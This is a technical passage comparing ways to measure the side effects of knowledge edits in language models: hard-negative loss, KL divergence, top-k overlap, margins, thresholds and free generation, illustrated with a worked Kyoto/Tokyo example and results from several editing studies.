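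The cap on general loss limits how much flattening could have contributed to Hewitt and colleagues' results. If all log-probabilities shrink by a small fraction δ, the loss on an answer changes by about

−δ × (loss − entropy)

Entropy here is the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. Flattening lowers the loss where the model's actual loss is higher than its entropy. On general text, a well-calibrated model's loss is about equal to its entropy, so the term that depends on their difference is close to zero, and flattening raises the loss by about δ²/2 times the variance of the log-probabilities under the model's own predictions.

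Suppose this variance is 4 and the general loss is 3 nats. The 1.0001 ball then allows a δ of about 1.2%. Even if the entropy of the company endings were zero, flattening by that much would lower the Backpack's loss on them by only 0.22 nats, while full finetuning and LoRA each lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-J, the limit would be 0.13 nats, and the actual falls were 0.16 and 0.26. This estimate is rough, and a model that was already overconfident on web text could flatten further. An edit could also flatten predictions only where names are likely, which would raise the general loss only slightly.

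### Settings chosen for success under a cap

Hewitt and colleagues reported hard-negative losses only for the settings with the highest success rate on the generalisation set. For companies, this indirectly favours settings with a low hard-negative loss, because the generalisation and hard-negative passages are so alike. A setting that makes names more likely in such passages raises the success rate and lowers the hard-negative loss. Selecting settings this way would exaggerate a shift towards the answer type, but only if the shift already existed.

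The cap is a second filter. Models whose general loss happened to fall always pass it, and they may also do slightly better on the hard negatives.

The published settings suggest that selection is not the whole explanation. On the Backpack's company task, LoRA won with the same settings in the 1.0001 and 1.00001 balls. Apart from chance, the two results can differ only because the looser ball let training run longer. The loss fell by 0.4 nats in the looser ball and by 0.2 in the stricter one, so it apparently kept falling as training continued. To show whether the fall is typical, Hewitt and colleagues would have to publish the hard-negative loss for every setting they tried.

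### Noise and number formats

It is unknown how noisy the hard-negative losses are. Hewitt and colleagues report standard errors, but the starting values printed beside them match the initial success rates (3.1% for the Backpack on companies), not the initial losses.

The direction of the changes is more informative. There are 24 results for full finetuning and LoRA, covering two datasets (companies and countries), two models and three balls. The loss fell in 21 of them, rounded to no change in three and never rose. Noise alone should produce about as many rises as falls. But the results for each dataset come from the same texts, so a peculiarity of those texts could push many of the results in the same direction.

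The passages are not independent either, because GPT-4 is instructed to write five about each company in a single conversation. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a test whose 8,139 items come from 264 templates. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole templates instead of single items. The equivalent for the hard negatives would be to resample companies.

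Number format is another possible source of error in MEMIT's results on Pythia. Hewitt and colleagues ran the Pythia models in bfloat16 but switched to float16, a more precise format, for MEMIT because it performed badly in bfloat16. Between 16 and 32, adjacent raw scores are 0.125 apart in bfloat16 and about 0.016 apart in float16. If they scored the unedited models in bfloat16, the added precision alone might have made the edited models look slightly better. This would fit a fall in loss that is small but occurs almost every time. Scoring the unedited models in float16 would show whether the format caused the fall.

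### Controls that would separate the explanations

Each row of the table below describes a test that changes one part of the company experiment. Each entry gives the expected result if the explanation at the top of its column is the main cause of the lower loss. All six tests are proposals, and no one appears to have published results from using any of them to study hard-negative loss.

| Control | Shift towards the answer type | Better recall | GPT prose | Lower confidence |
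|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the executives among the edited companies | Still falls | Falls less | Still falls | Still falls |
| Edit in the same template with another answer type, such as founding years | Little or no fall | May still fall | Still falls | Still falls |
| Score passages about invented companies and executives | Still falls | No fall | Still falls | Still falls |
| Have people rewrite the hard negatives in another style | Still falls | Still falls | Little or no fall | Still falls |
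| Split the loss into type and choice | Type loss falls | Choice loss falls | Mostly type loss falls | Either may fall |
| Rescale both models to the same confidence | Still falls | Still falls | Still falls | Little or no fall |

If selection is the cause, the drop in loss should disappear when you average over all the settings tried. If noise is the cause, the drop should disappear when you repeat the edits and test them on new passages.

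An answer swap should stay within one relation, so that the false answer to who heads Renault is the head of another company and not a city. The RippleEdits benchmark already contains false edits of this kind. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) explains that the benchmark's false answers come from the same relation, so the capital of France might become London.

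Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used shuffled answers to study a different side effect. After editing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with CounterFact's false facts, Anand asked it about facts outside the edits and measured how strongly it preferred its remembered answers to those in a supplied document. Editing made this preference vary less from fact to fact. After 100 edits with an aggressive version of LoRA, the spread was 0.45 times its original size when the edits used their own targets and 0.49 times when they used shuffled ones. Anand therefore attributed the reduction to finetuning in general, not to the content of the edits.

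Shuffling works as a control only for small sets of edits. After 1,000 shuffled edits, Qwen's accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.75% to 38.75% with LoRA and to 28.25% with MEMIT, which is close to guessing. After 100 shuffled edits with MEMIT, accuracy was still 61.75%. Hewitt and colleagues' company and country sets are about that size, so the control should be feasible for them.

Given Jang and colleagues' results, editing with shuffled answers could also improve recall. A fall in loss after shuffled edits would therefore rule out a benefit from the truth of the edited facts, but not better recall of other facts. If the loss also falls on hard negatives about invented companies, better recall can't explain that fall, because the executives don't exist. Researchers can also sort the real hard negatives by whether the original model could recall the relevant facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages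 Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sorts questions by how consistently a model answers them correctly under varied prompts. If better recall is the cause, the loss should barely fall on facts the model never got right.

Zhang and Wu's rewritten abstracts are the closest published equivalent of style-matched passages. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a related design, in which the training texts include an ordinary version of each invented fact and a randomly jumbled one with the same keywords. This lets a researcher separate the effect of the words from the effect of the claim. In the study of the Korean model, the researchers kept the prompts, the training procedure and the amount of data fixed and changed only the form of the training answers. That change alone reversed the direction of a side effect on a test of social bias.

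Rescaling is the least explored of the controls. Hasegawa and colleagues left it to future work. Anand fitted a temperature that gave the unedited model the same confidence as the edited one, but reported no separate result for it. A researcher could fit one temperature for each model on ordinary web text, then compare the models' losses on the hard negatives. This would correct for a general change in confidence, but not for one that occurs only where names are likely.

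## Scoring side effects by the true answer or by change from the original model

When an edit about Japan's capital makes "Kyoto" more probable at the end of a sentence about temples, a researcher could count the change as an improvement or a side effect. Hewitt and colleagues considered requiring the edited model to predict exactly what it predicted before on hard negatives. They chose to score it on the true answer instead, because better predictions of that answer are usually useful, even where the canonical examples don't imply them.

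Liu and colleagues took the opposite position in January 2026. They define an edit's specificity as how similar the model's behaviour is before and after the edit, on questions the edit should not affect. By this definition, improving an unrelated answer is as much a side effect as making it worse. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* also counts any deviation on an unrelated query as a violation of locality.

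Scoring the true answer makes the most sense when the original predictions were poor. The unedited Backpack, for example, gave almost no probability to the right names in the company hard negatives, and there is little reason to preserve that. But tests cover only a small sample of a model's uses, which is a reason to score change from the original model instead. If an edit changes predictions where it should not apply, it may have made them worse on untested texts even if it improved them on the tested ones.

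Hewitt and colleagues were willing to penalise change from the original model, as their finetuning penalty did on general text, but they didn't judge the hard negatives by that change.

### Three objections to fixed answers

Liu and colleagues object that a model may not have given the dataset's answer even before the edit, that an answer's wording can make it easy to predict without any knowledge, and that most scores record a gradual change as only a pass or a fail.

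To see how common the first two problems are, they had an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 specificity questions from ZsRE. Another language model, gpt-5-nano, judged whether each answer agreed with the dataset's. They then scored the unedited model in two standard ways.

| Model's own answer | Share of questions | Exact wording of the dataset's answer | Token accuracy under teacher forcing |
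|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the dataset | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| Disagreed with the dataset | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% |

On two thirds of the questions, the model did not know the dataset's answer before the edit, so the edit could not damage that knowledge. Even when the model agreed with the dataset, it almost never used the same words. For example, a model that answers "MIT" fails a test that requires "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

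Token accuracy is more lenient, but it barely depends on whether the model knows the answer. Suppose the question is where a man called Mike works, and the right answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology". A model that knows nothing about Mike will probably get the first token wrong. Under teacher forcing, the program then supplies "Illinois", and the model can guess "Institute of Technology" from that word alone, whatever the question was. If each word is one token, the model scores 75%. (Mistakes by gpt-5-nano could also have narrowed the gap between 40.6% and 37.6%, by putting some answers in the wrong group.)

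The same problem affects CounterFact's comparison of the true answer with the edit target. The unedited model passed on 97.6% of the questions where it agreed with the dataset, but also on 81.2% of those where it didn't. Some of that 81.2% may reflect partial knowledge, since a model can rank the right answer above a particular wrong one even when it would give a different answer itself. The test also misses any change that leaves the true answer ahead of the false one. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 60% to 6% while the false answer rises to 5%, the model still passes.

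These objections apply only partly to the score Hewitt and colleagues used. Loss is continuous, so it changes with even small shifts in an answer's probability. They also reported the difference in loss between the edited and original models, which removes any advantage that an answer's wording gives it in both. But the loss depends on the probability of a single answer, so an edit could redistribute all the remaining probability among other words without affecting the score.

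### KL divergence in the Kyoto example

KL divergence covers the whole distribution. If P(w) is the probability of the next token w under the original model and Q(w) its probability under the edited one, the divergence from the original to the edited model is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The logarithm is the amount by which the loss on w rises. KL divergence is therefore the average rise in loss if the next token were drawn from the original model's own predictions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

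The next table shows the formula applied to the invented edit that raised the probability of "Kyoto" from 0.15 to 0.20, with "other cities" and "other words" each counted as a single token.

| Continuation | Before | After | Change in loss | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.29 | −0.043 |
| Tokyo | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.072 |
| Other cities | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.51 | −0.031 |
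| Other words | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.34 | +0.236 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | +0.090 |

The edit lowered the loss on the true answer by 0.29 nats, and the divergence from the original model is 0.09 nats. This would be an improvement under Hewitt and colleagues' score but a side effect under Liu and colleagues' definition.

The total divergence also doesn't show which part of the prediction changed. Of the 0.090 nats, 0.082 come from the rise in the total probability of cities and 0.008 from the change in each city's share of it. But the change in shares wiped out Kyoto's lead over Tokyo. A general rise in the probability of one answer type can therefore account for most of the divergence even when the more serious damage is to the choice among answers of that type.

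The divergence also depends on the order of the two models. It is 0.10 nats from the edited model to the original. Liu and colleagues compute it from the original model to the edited one, while Hewitt and colleagues compute their training penalty in the other direction, so their values would not be directly comparable.

### Scores that follow the strength of an edit

Liu and colleagues measure KL divergence at the last token of the question, where the model predicts how its answer will begin. The input contains no part of the answer, so earlier answer tokens can't make later ones easier to predict. They don't present this measure as new, and they use it mainly as a baseline for top-k overlap, a score that is easier to interpret. Top-k overlap is the percentage of the original model's k most probable tokens that are still among the k most probable after the edit. With k = 1, it measures how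 often the most probable token stays the same. With larger k, it ignores the order and exact probabilities of the tokens.

They tested these scores by making 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT and varying λ, the weight MEMIT gives to leaving other inputs undisturbed. A lower λ permits larger side effects. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE:

| λ | Exact answer (%) | Token accuracy (%) | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap (%) |
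|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.2 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.6 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 3.6 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (usual value) | 5.2 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 4.6 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 4.8 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

At the usual value of λ, the edited model started its answer with a different token on more than half of the unrelated questions, yet its scores against the dataset's answers rose. This resembles the puzzle of the hard negatives, though the experiment is different and the model is newer. A plausible reason is that the model learned the dataset's short-answer format from the 2,000 edits. Its original answers almost never used the dataset's wording, even when they agreed with it. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they treat the rise as further evidence that fixed answers are a poor basis for comparison.

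Kendall's τ measures how closely each score follows the strength of the constraint. It is a rank correlation that is 1 when two quantities put the cases in the same order. Here it compares each score with the average size of the disturbance inside the edited layers, ignoring the sign of the correlation. KL divergence and top-k overlap reached 1.00 on both datasets. On ZsRE, exact answers reached 0.73 and token accuracy 0.60, but both correlations were in the wrong direction because the scores tended to improve as the disturbance grew. On CounterFact, exact answers reached only 0.20, again in the wrong direction. The comparison between the true answer and the edit target reached 0.87 in the right direction, but the score varied by only 2.6 percentage points, compared with 25.9 for top-1 overlap.

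The pattern was less clear for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On CounterFact, the comparison with the edit target also had a correlation of 1.00, and it varied by 17.3 points. On ZsRE, the correlation for KL divergence was 0.73, because the divergence fell slightly at the weakest constraint, while the correlation for top-k overlap was still 1.00.

The choice of score also changes which editing methods appear safest. On ZsRE, a Llama model edited with AdaEdit had a token accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 43.3% for MEMIT. But AdaEdit left the most probable token unchanged on only 13.8% of questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT, and its divergence from the original model was nearly four times as large. Across ten methods, the correlation between the rankings on the two datasets was 0.97 when methods were ranked by top-1 overlap and 0.28 when they were ranked by exact answers.

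### From CounterFact+ to KLOD

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) had already used KL divergence to detect side effects that CounterFact misses. In one example, an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome also raises the score of "Vatican". CounterFact would miss this because it would compare only "Paris" with "Rome". The paper's measure, neighbourhood KL divergence, covers every possible next token on CounterFact's prompts about neighbouring subjects.

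The CounterFact+ benchmark also makes the prompts harder by placing the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows results for single edits to GPT-J. The finetuning method changes one layer and limits the size of the change.

| Model | True answer preferred, CounterFact | True answer preferred, CounterFact+ | Growth in KL divergence |
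|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | |
| Finetuning | 79% | 54% | 1.6 times |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 5 times |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 11 times |

MEMIT had the lowest divergence on CounterFact, but finetuning had the lowest on CounterFact+. Both scores showed this reversal. The unedited model also did worse on CounterFact+, so part of the fall in the preference for true answers comes from the prompts themselves. The published divergences are only about one to 18 millionths, so they are useful for comparing methods within that experiment but not for comparison with the values in later papers.

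*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to inputs that don't correspond to any text. Its benchmark, EVK-Bench, starts with 2,000 CounterFact prompts and adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, which produces 6,000 inputs near the edited facts. These inputs have no true answer, so the benchmark can measure only change. It uses the cosine similarity between the original and edited models' internal states at the last token, multiplied by 100, rather than KL divergence.

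After 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit, 99.6% of the CounterFact edits succeeded, but the cosine similarity was 67.7 on the noisy inputs and 75.6 on ordinary prompts related to the edited facts. The team concluded that conventional benchmarks may overestimate how robust editing methods are. But success rates and cosine similarities are on different scales, and a change in an internal state may not change the model's predictions much. On Llama 3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had nearly the same similarity on noisy inputs (83.7 and 83.3), although AlphaEdit scored seven points higher on CounterFact's specificity test.

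To try to prevent the changes, the team adds a KL divergence penalty during training that keeps the edited model's predictions on noisy inputs close to the original's. Adding this penalty to AlphaEdit raised Llama 3's specificity on CounterFact from 77.2% to 80.0%, so reducing change also helped preserve the preference for true answers.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) makes preserving the original model's predictions a central part of finetuning. Ordinary finetuning keeps raising the edit target's probability towards 1 and doesn't control how the rest of the probability is divided. KLOD stops raising the target's probability once it reaches 85%, and adds two penalties based on KL divergence. The first applies where the model predicts the target. It leaves out the target, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and keeps them close to the original model's. The second preserves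 the predictions within the prompt.

In an edit about Japan's capital, the penalty on the remaining probabilities would discourage "Kyoto" from becoming more likely relative to a word such as "near" after "The capital of Japan is". It should therefore counteract a general boost to city names on the edited prompt. Jeong and colleagues didn't test whether the penalty prevents such a boost on hard negatives.

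One experiment compared KLOD with two other finetuning methods after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Locality here is the percentage of tokens on unrelated prompts for which the edited model's prediction matches the original model's.

| Method | Edits learned (%) | Reworded prompts (%) | Locality (%) | KL divergence on unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 1.126 |
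| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 10.135 |
| OVERTONE | 99.80 | 58.12 | 1.83 | 9.729 |

KLOD preserved far more of the original predictions but generalised somewhat less well. Without the penalty on the remaining probabilities, its locality was only 9.15%. Even with both penalties, more than half of the predictions on unrelated prompts changed. Only about a fifth of these changes were to a token from the edit target, so checking only for target tokens would miss most of them.

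### Change without a direction

The locality score in KLOD counts every changed prediction as damage, even when the change corrects a wrong answer. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a score against true answers "would measure a different quantity". Their results don't show how many of the changes were improvements.

KL divergence has the same limitation. Suppose another edit to the Kyoto example lowers the total probability of cities from 0.30 to 0.136 without changing any city's share of that total. The divergence is again 0.09 nats, but the probability of "Kyoto" falls from 0.15 to 0.068 and its loss rises by 0.79 nats, whereas the first edit lowered that loss.

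The close match between divergence and λ doesn't settle the dispute either, because MEMIT's constraint penalises changes inside the model and one would expect a measure of change to follow it. Liu and colleagues accept that the strength of the constraint doesn't fully determine specificity. Their experiments show that KL divergence and top-k overlap are sensitive measures of change, but not that all change is harmful. They also note that the last token of a question can't represent everything the model would write next.

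Researchers can describe a change as well as measure its size. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method that proposes verbal descriptions of how two models' texts differ, then checks them. In one case, an edit moved scores on standard persona tests by only about 0.015 on average, but the method confirmed an average of 41 differences on the Anthropic part of the tests alone. Some of the side effects, such as promotional content and occasional hate speech, barely changed scores based on single tokens. A divergence might have detected these effects, but a description is needed to show that they are undesirable.

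*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports both kinds of score for a new editing method, adding KL divergence and top-k overlap to the usual specificity scores on CounterFact and ZsRE.

### Reading the two scores together

Whether a divergence is large depends on how much the true answer's probability rose. Raising the probability of "Kyoto" from 0.15 to 0.20 requires a divergence of at least 0.008 nats, which occurs when the probabilities of all other continuations shrink in proportion. The invented edit had a divergence of 0.09 nats, about eleven times the minimum, so most of the change was not needed for the gain. If the true answer's probability didn't change, the minimum is zero.

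| Loss on the true answer | Divergence near the minimum | Divergence well above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | The true answer gained and little else changed. The model may recall this fact better, or the gain may be noise. | Other predictions changed too. A lift for the answer type is possible, but so are lower confidence and learning combined with side effects. |
| Stays the same or rises | If the loss is unchanged, the edit had little effect here. If it rose, the true answer lost probability and little else changed. | The edit changed predictions that it should have left alone, without helping the true answer. |

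The true-answer score is least reliable when the loss stays the same but the divergence is large. Suppose an edit leaves "Kyoto" at 0.15 but raises "Tokyo" from 0.09 to 0.40, with all the added probability taken from words that aren't cities. The loss on "Kyoto" doesn't change, but the divergence is 0.28 nats, and the model now strongly favours Tokyo in a sentence about old temples.

KL divergence is less sensitive than the loss to changes in the probability of very improbable answers. If an edit to the Backpack raised only the right executive's probability, from one in 80 million to one in 54 million, the loss would fall by 0.4 nats, but the divergence over whole names would be about a billionth of a nat. If the loss fell by the same amount because the total probability of people's names rose from 40% to 60%, the divergence would be at least 0.08 nats. Measuring both scores on the company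 hard negatives could therefore distinguish a gain for one executive from a broader change.

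## What margins, thresholds and free generation show

The loss on "Kyoto" and the KL divergence don't directly show whether an edited model still gives "Kyoto" a higher probability than "Tokyo" in a sentence about old temples. Researchers can also set a threshold, compare two answers, correct for how common an answer is, or have the model generate the answer. The table applies these measures to the same invented edit, which raised the probability of "Kyoto" from 0.15 to 0.20 and of "Tokyo" from 0.09 to 0.20.

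| Measure | Before | After | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on "Kyoto" (nats) | 1.90 | 1.61 | Better |
| Threshold of 18% for "Kyoto" | Fail | Pass | Better |
| Margin of "Kyoto" over "Tokyo" (nats) | 0.51 | 0 | Worse |
| "Kyoto" compared with a neutral prompt (nats) | 3.22 | 3.22 | No change |
| "Kyoto" in 1,000 generated continuations | 150 | 200 | Better |
| "Tokyo" in 1,000 generated continuations | 90 | 200 | Worse |

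### Thresholds

A threshold excludes changes too small to matter in practice, such as the rise in the Backpack's probability for a chief executive from one in 80 million to one in 54 million.

However, when a test sets a threshold on one answer's probability, a shift towards an answer type can still lift answers over it, but only those that were just below. If an edit makes every executive's name 1.5 times as likely, all names that had a probability between 3.3% and 5% will now pass the company test, even if the model has learned nothing about those executives. In the country test, the same would happen to capitals between 13.3% and 20%.

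In the generalisation tests by Hewitt and colleagues, this weakness affects the country, company and temporal tests. Only the gender and hard syntax tests compare two answers. Stereoset has the same weakness in reverse, because a model passes if it gives the stereotype a probability below 0.1%. An edit that made all words for personality traits less likely would raise the success rate without changing what the model associates with any group.

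On GPT-J, LoRA raised the success rate on companies by 16.6 points in the 1.0001 ball, or about 67 of the 403 paragraphs. By a rough calculation, a general boost to names would explain the fall in hard-negative loss if it made them about 1.3 times as likely. If the boost was similar in the generalisation paragraphs, it would lift an executive over the 5% threshold only from a starting probability of at least 3.8%. It is unlikely that 67 paragraphs started between 3.8% and 5%, so most of the gain was probably real learning. A boost could explain the Backpack's gain of 0.4 points under full finetuning, which would take only two paragraphs just below the threshold.

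### Margins

A margin compares the right answer with a named wrong one. If both are cities, the probability of the answer type appears in both terms and cancels:

log p(Kyoto) − log p(Tokyo)
= [log p(city) + log p(Kyoto | city)] − [log p(city) + log p(Tokyo | city)]
= log p(Kyoto | city) − log p(Tokyo | city)

Adding the same amount to every city's raw score therefore leaves the margin at 0.51 nats. In the invented edit, the margin falls to zero because "Tokyo" gains more than "Kyoto". The loss on "Kyoto" improves in both cases, so only the margin distinguishes them.

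For the country hard negatives, the natural comparison is between the correct answer and the capital named in the edit. For the company hard negatives, the correct answer should be compared both with executives in the training set and with other executives. If the name of WeWork's chief executive becomes less likely relative to the first group but not the second, the model has started to give the trained names where they don't belong. Hewitt and colleagues published no such margins for these two datasets.

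A margin can be useless if the rival is badly chosen. If the rival isn't a city, a general boost to city names raises the margin. For example, if the probability of "near" falls from 0.07 before the edit to 0.05 afterwards, the margin of "Kyoto" over "near" rises from 0.76 to 1.39 nats, which looks like an improvement. A city that nobody would expect, such as Nairobi, is also a poor rival, because "Kyoto" would stay far ahead of it even if the model had begun to confuse Kyoto with Tokyo. And a margin over Tokyo can't show that Osaka has overtaken both.

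A margin can also improve while the model becomes less likely to give either answer. If "Kyoto" fell from 0.15 to 0.015 and "Tokyo" from 0.09 to 0.003, the margin would rise to 1.61 nats, even though the model would rarely write "Kyoto". Hewitt and colleagues point out that the gender task similarly requires "he" and "she" to be balanced with each other, not to be likely compared with other pronouns.

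A model may also divide its probability for one answer among several names. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, this can't affect the choice between listed options if the total probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If one option has 0.55 and the next 0.35, the gap is 0.20, so the remaining 0.10 can't reverse their order. In the Kyoto passage before the edit, the gap is 0.06 and the probability outside the two cities is 0.76, so the condition doesn't rule out a reversal.

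### Comparing an answer with a neutral prompt

Some test texts have no obvious rival answer. A researcher can instead compare the answer's probability in the test text with its probability after a prompt that gives little information. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed this correction for multiple-choice tests:

corrected score = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | neutral prompt)

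The corrected score is meant to stop a common wrong answer from beating a right answer in unusual wording. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.". The corrected score compares an answer's probability after the full question with its probability after a neutral prompt, which is usually the end of the question. For "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is "because", so the score measures how much more likely "it was 3am" becomes when "The bar closed" is included.

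The correction helped on most of the tests. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on ARC Easy, another set of school science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

Holtzman and colleagues compared answers within a single model, but the same correction could be used before and after an edit. Suppose the neutral prompt is "They flew out and visited", and the edit raises the probability of "Kyoto" there from 0.006 to 0.008. If "Kyoto" is 25 times as likely in the passage about temples as after the neutral prompt, both before and after the edit, its uncorrected score in the passage rises by 0.29 nats, but its corrected score stays at ln 25, or 3.22 nats. The score for "Kyoto" alone still doesn't show that "Tokyo" has caught up.

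The correction can also remove too much. Suppose cities have 95% of the probability after "throughout the city of" and 10% after the neutral prompt. A boost that doubles the 10% raises the 95% only to about 98%. Every city's corrected score then falls by 0.66 nats, although the cities' probabilities relative to one another have not changed in either context. Cities should therefore have about as much probability after the neutral prompt as after the test text.

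Wiegreffe and colleagues identify another bias, which gives an artificially low score to an answer that fits many questions. This would probably lower Tokyo's score more than Kyoto's, which could hide part of Tokyo's gain. They also found that the correction always raised accuracy when the prompt left out the answer options, but generally lowered it for models that do best when the prompt includes the options, such as FLAN-T5.

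### Training on right and wrong answers

These corrections matter more because training on right answers hardly makes plausible wrong ones less likely, as Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* They finetuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 science questions from the ARC benchmark, each paired with its right answer. Accuracy on 1,172 other questions rose from 60% to 66%. The right answers became more likely during training, but the likelihood of the strongest wrong answer barely fell.

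They then trained a second version of the model on wrong answers, which they call negative examples. (Unlike hard negatives, these are false.) For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the first version might learn "table salt" and the second "salt water". To choose an answer, Hamdan and Yuret subtracted its log-likelihood under the second version from its log-likelihood under the first:

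score = log p(answer | question, trained on right answers) − log p(answer | question, trained on wrong answers)

This raised accuracy to 81%. Doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one on average. The second version made plausible wrong answers much more likely and right answers less likely, even though its finetuning included no right answers.

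Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the pretrained model already had the relevant knowledge, but that the probability it gave to other plausible answers obscured it. Another possibility is that the second version partly learned how wrong options tend to be worded. Their method raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations, from 85% to 96%. The test's developers used GPT-2 to generate candidate endings, as Holtzman and colleagues explain, so some of this gain could come from recognising machine-written text. Even wrong answers from unrelated HellaSwag questions raised accuracy on ARC to about 70%, although wrong options from the same question worked best.

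Like the first version's training, the company and country edits use only right answers. The experiment is therefore a reason to expect that such edits can lower the loss on a name without increasing its lead over similar names. It doesn't show that this happened here, because Hamdan and Yuret trained on thousands of questions with no cap on general loss.

### Letting the model write the answer

In ordinary use, nobody supplies a model with the start of the right answer. It writes one token at a time, and an early mistake affects everything after it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how well edits hold up under these conditions. (They are not the team that developed FisherEdit.)

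They built a benchmark, QAEdit, with 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they selected the questions the model got wrong and applied edits to correct them, one at a time. They also used 10,000 edits each from zsRE and CounterFact. They compared six editing methods under the usual test and a more realistic one, which differs in four ways:

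- The prompt includes an instruction or other context, instead of only the question used for the edit.
- The model continues from its own tokens, without teacher forcing.
- The model decides when to stop, whereas the usual test cuts the answer to the length of the edit target.
- Another language model judges whether the whole answer is correct, instead of a program counting matching tokens.

The average success rate fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. These drops reflect all four changes, not just teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues separated the changes in experiments with Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row below adds one change to the row above it and gives the success rate in percent.

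| Test | Finetuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| With an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Without teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judged by a language model | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered MEMIT's score by 12 points, and letting the model end its own output lowered it by another 17.5. The effect of each change depends on the others. With the edit's exact prompt and no instruction, removing teacher forcing lowered MEMIT's score by less than four points. The scores of WISE and GRACE, which store edits in added components, fell far more than those of the other methods.

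The drop in the last row comes partly from answers that start correctly and then go wrong. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name several times. Another gave the right date for April Fools' Day but added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. Both are failures for a user, but a model that starts with the right answer has learned more than one that never gives it. Researchers who want to know what a model learned from an edit should therefore report the accuracy of the first answer separately from the quality of the rest.

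Free generation alone also doesn't remove the effect of an answer type. When a program samples answers from the model's distribution, the share of continuations that begin with a given token estimates that token's probability. In the Kyoto example, a researcher who counted only "Kyoto" would see a rise from 150 to 200 in 1,000 continuations and make the same mistake as with the loss. The researcher would notice the mistake only by also counting the continuations that say "Tokyo".

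Many evaluations, including the one by Yang and colleagues, instead always take the most probable token. This shows what the model would usually write, but it misses any change that leaves the same token most probable. Neither approach would detect the change in the Backpack's company results, since the right executive's name would almost never appear before or after the edit.

### Rankings that depend on the score

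If all these measures reflected the same success, they would at least rank editing methods in the same order. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested this on 2,048 examples from each of four datasets, with 16 edits at a time. They compared MEMIT, LoRA and two methods that put edited facts in the prompt instead of changing the weights. One inserts all the edited facts, and the other retrieves the four most relevant to the question.

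The table gives GPT-J's CounterFact scores in percent. They combine results on prompts about the edited facts and about neighbouring facts, so the unedited model also passes some of the prompts.

| Method | Tokens of the expected answer ranked first | Expected answer more probable than its rival | Expected answer appears in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts in the prompt | 39.1 | 79.4 | 51.1 |
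| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 36.5 | 80.0 | 50.5 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 68.8 | 44.2 |
| MEMIT | 31.2 | 86.6 | 46.2 |
| Unedited | 9.5 | 61.4 | 20.0 |

MEMIT came first among the four methods when the test compared two answers, last when it counted top-ranked tokens, and third when the model wrote freely. The same pattern appeared with GPT-2 XL. A likely reason is that MEMIT often ranks the right answer above its rival but not above every other word, and a margin measures only the comparison with the rival. Pohl and colleagues conclude that CounterFact's comparison of two answers appears to favour MEMIT.

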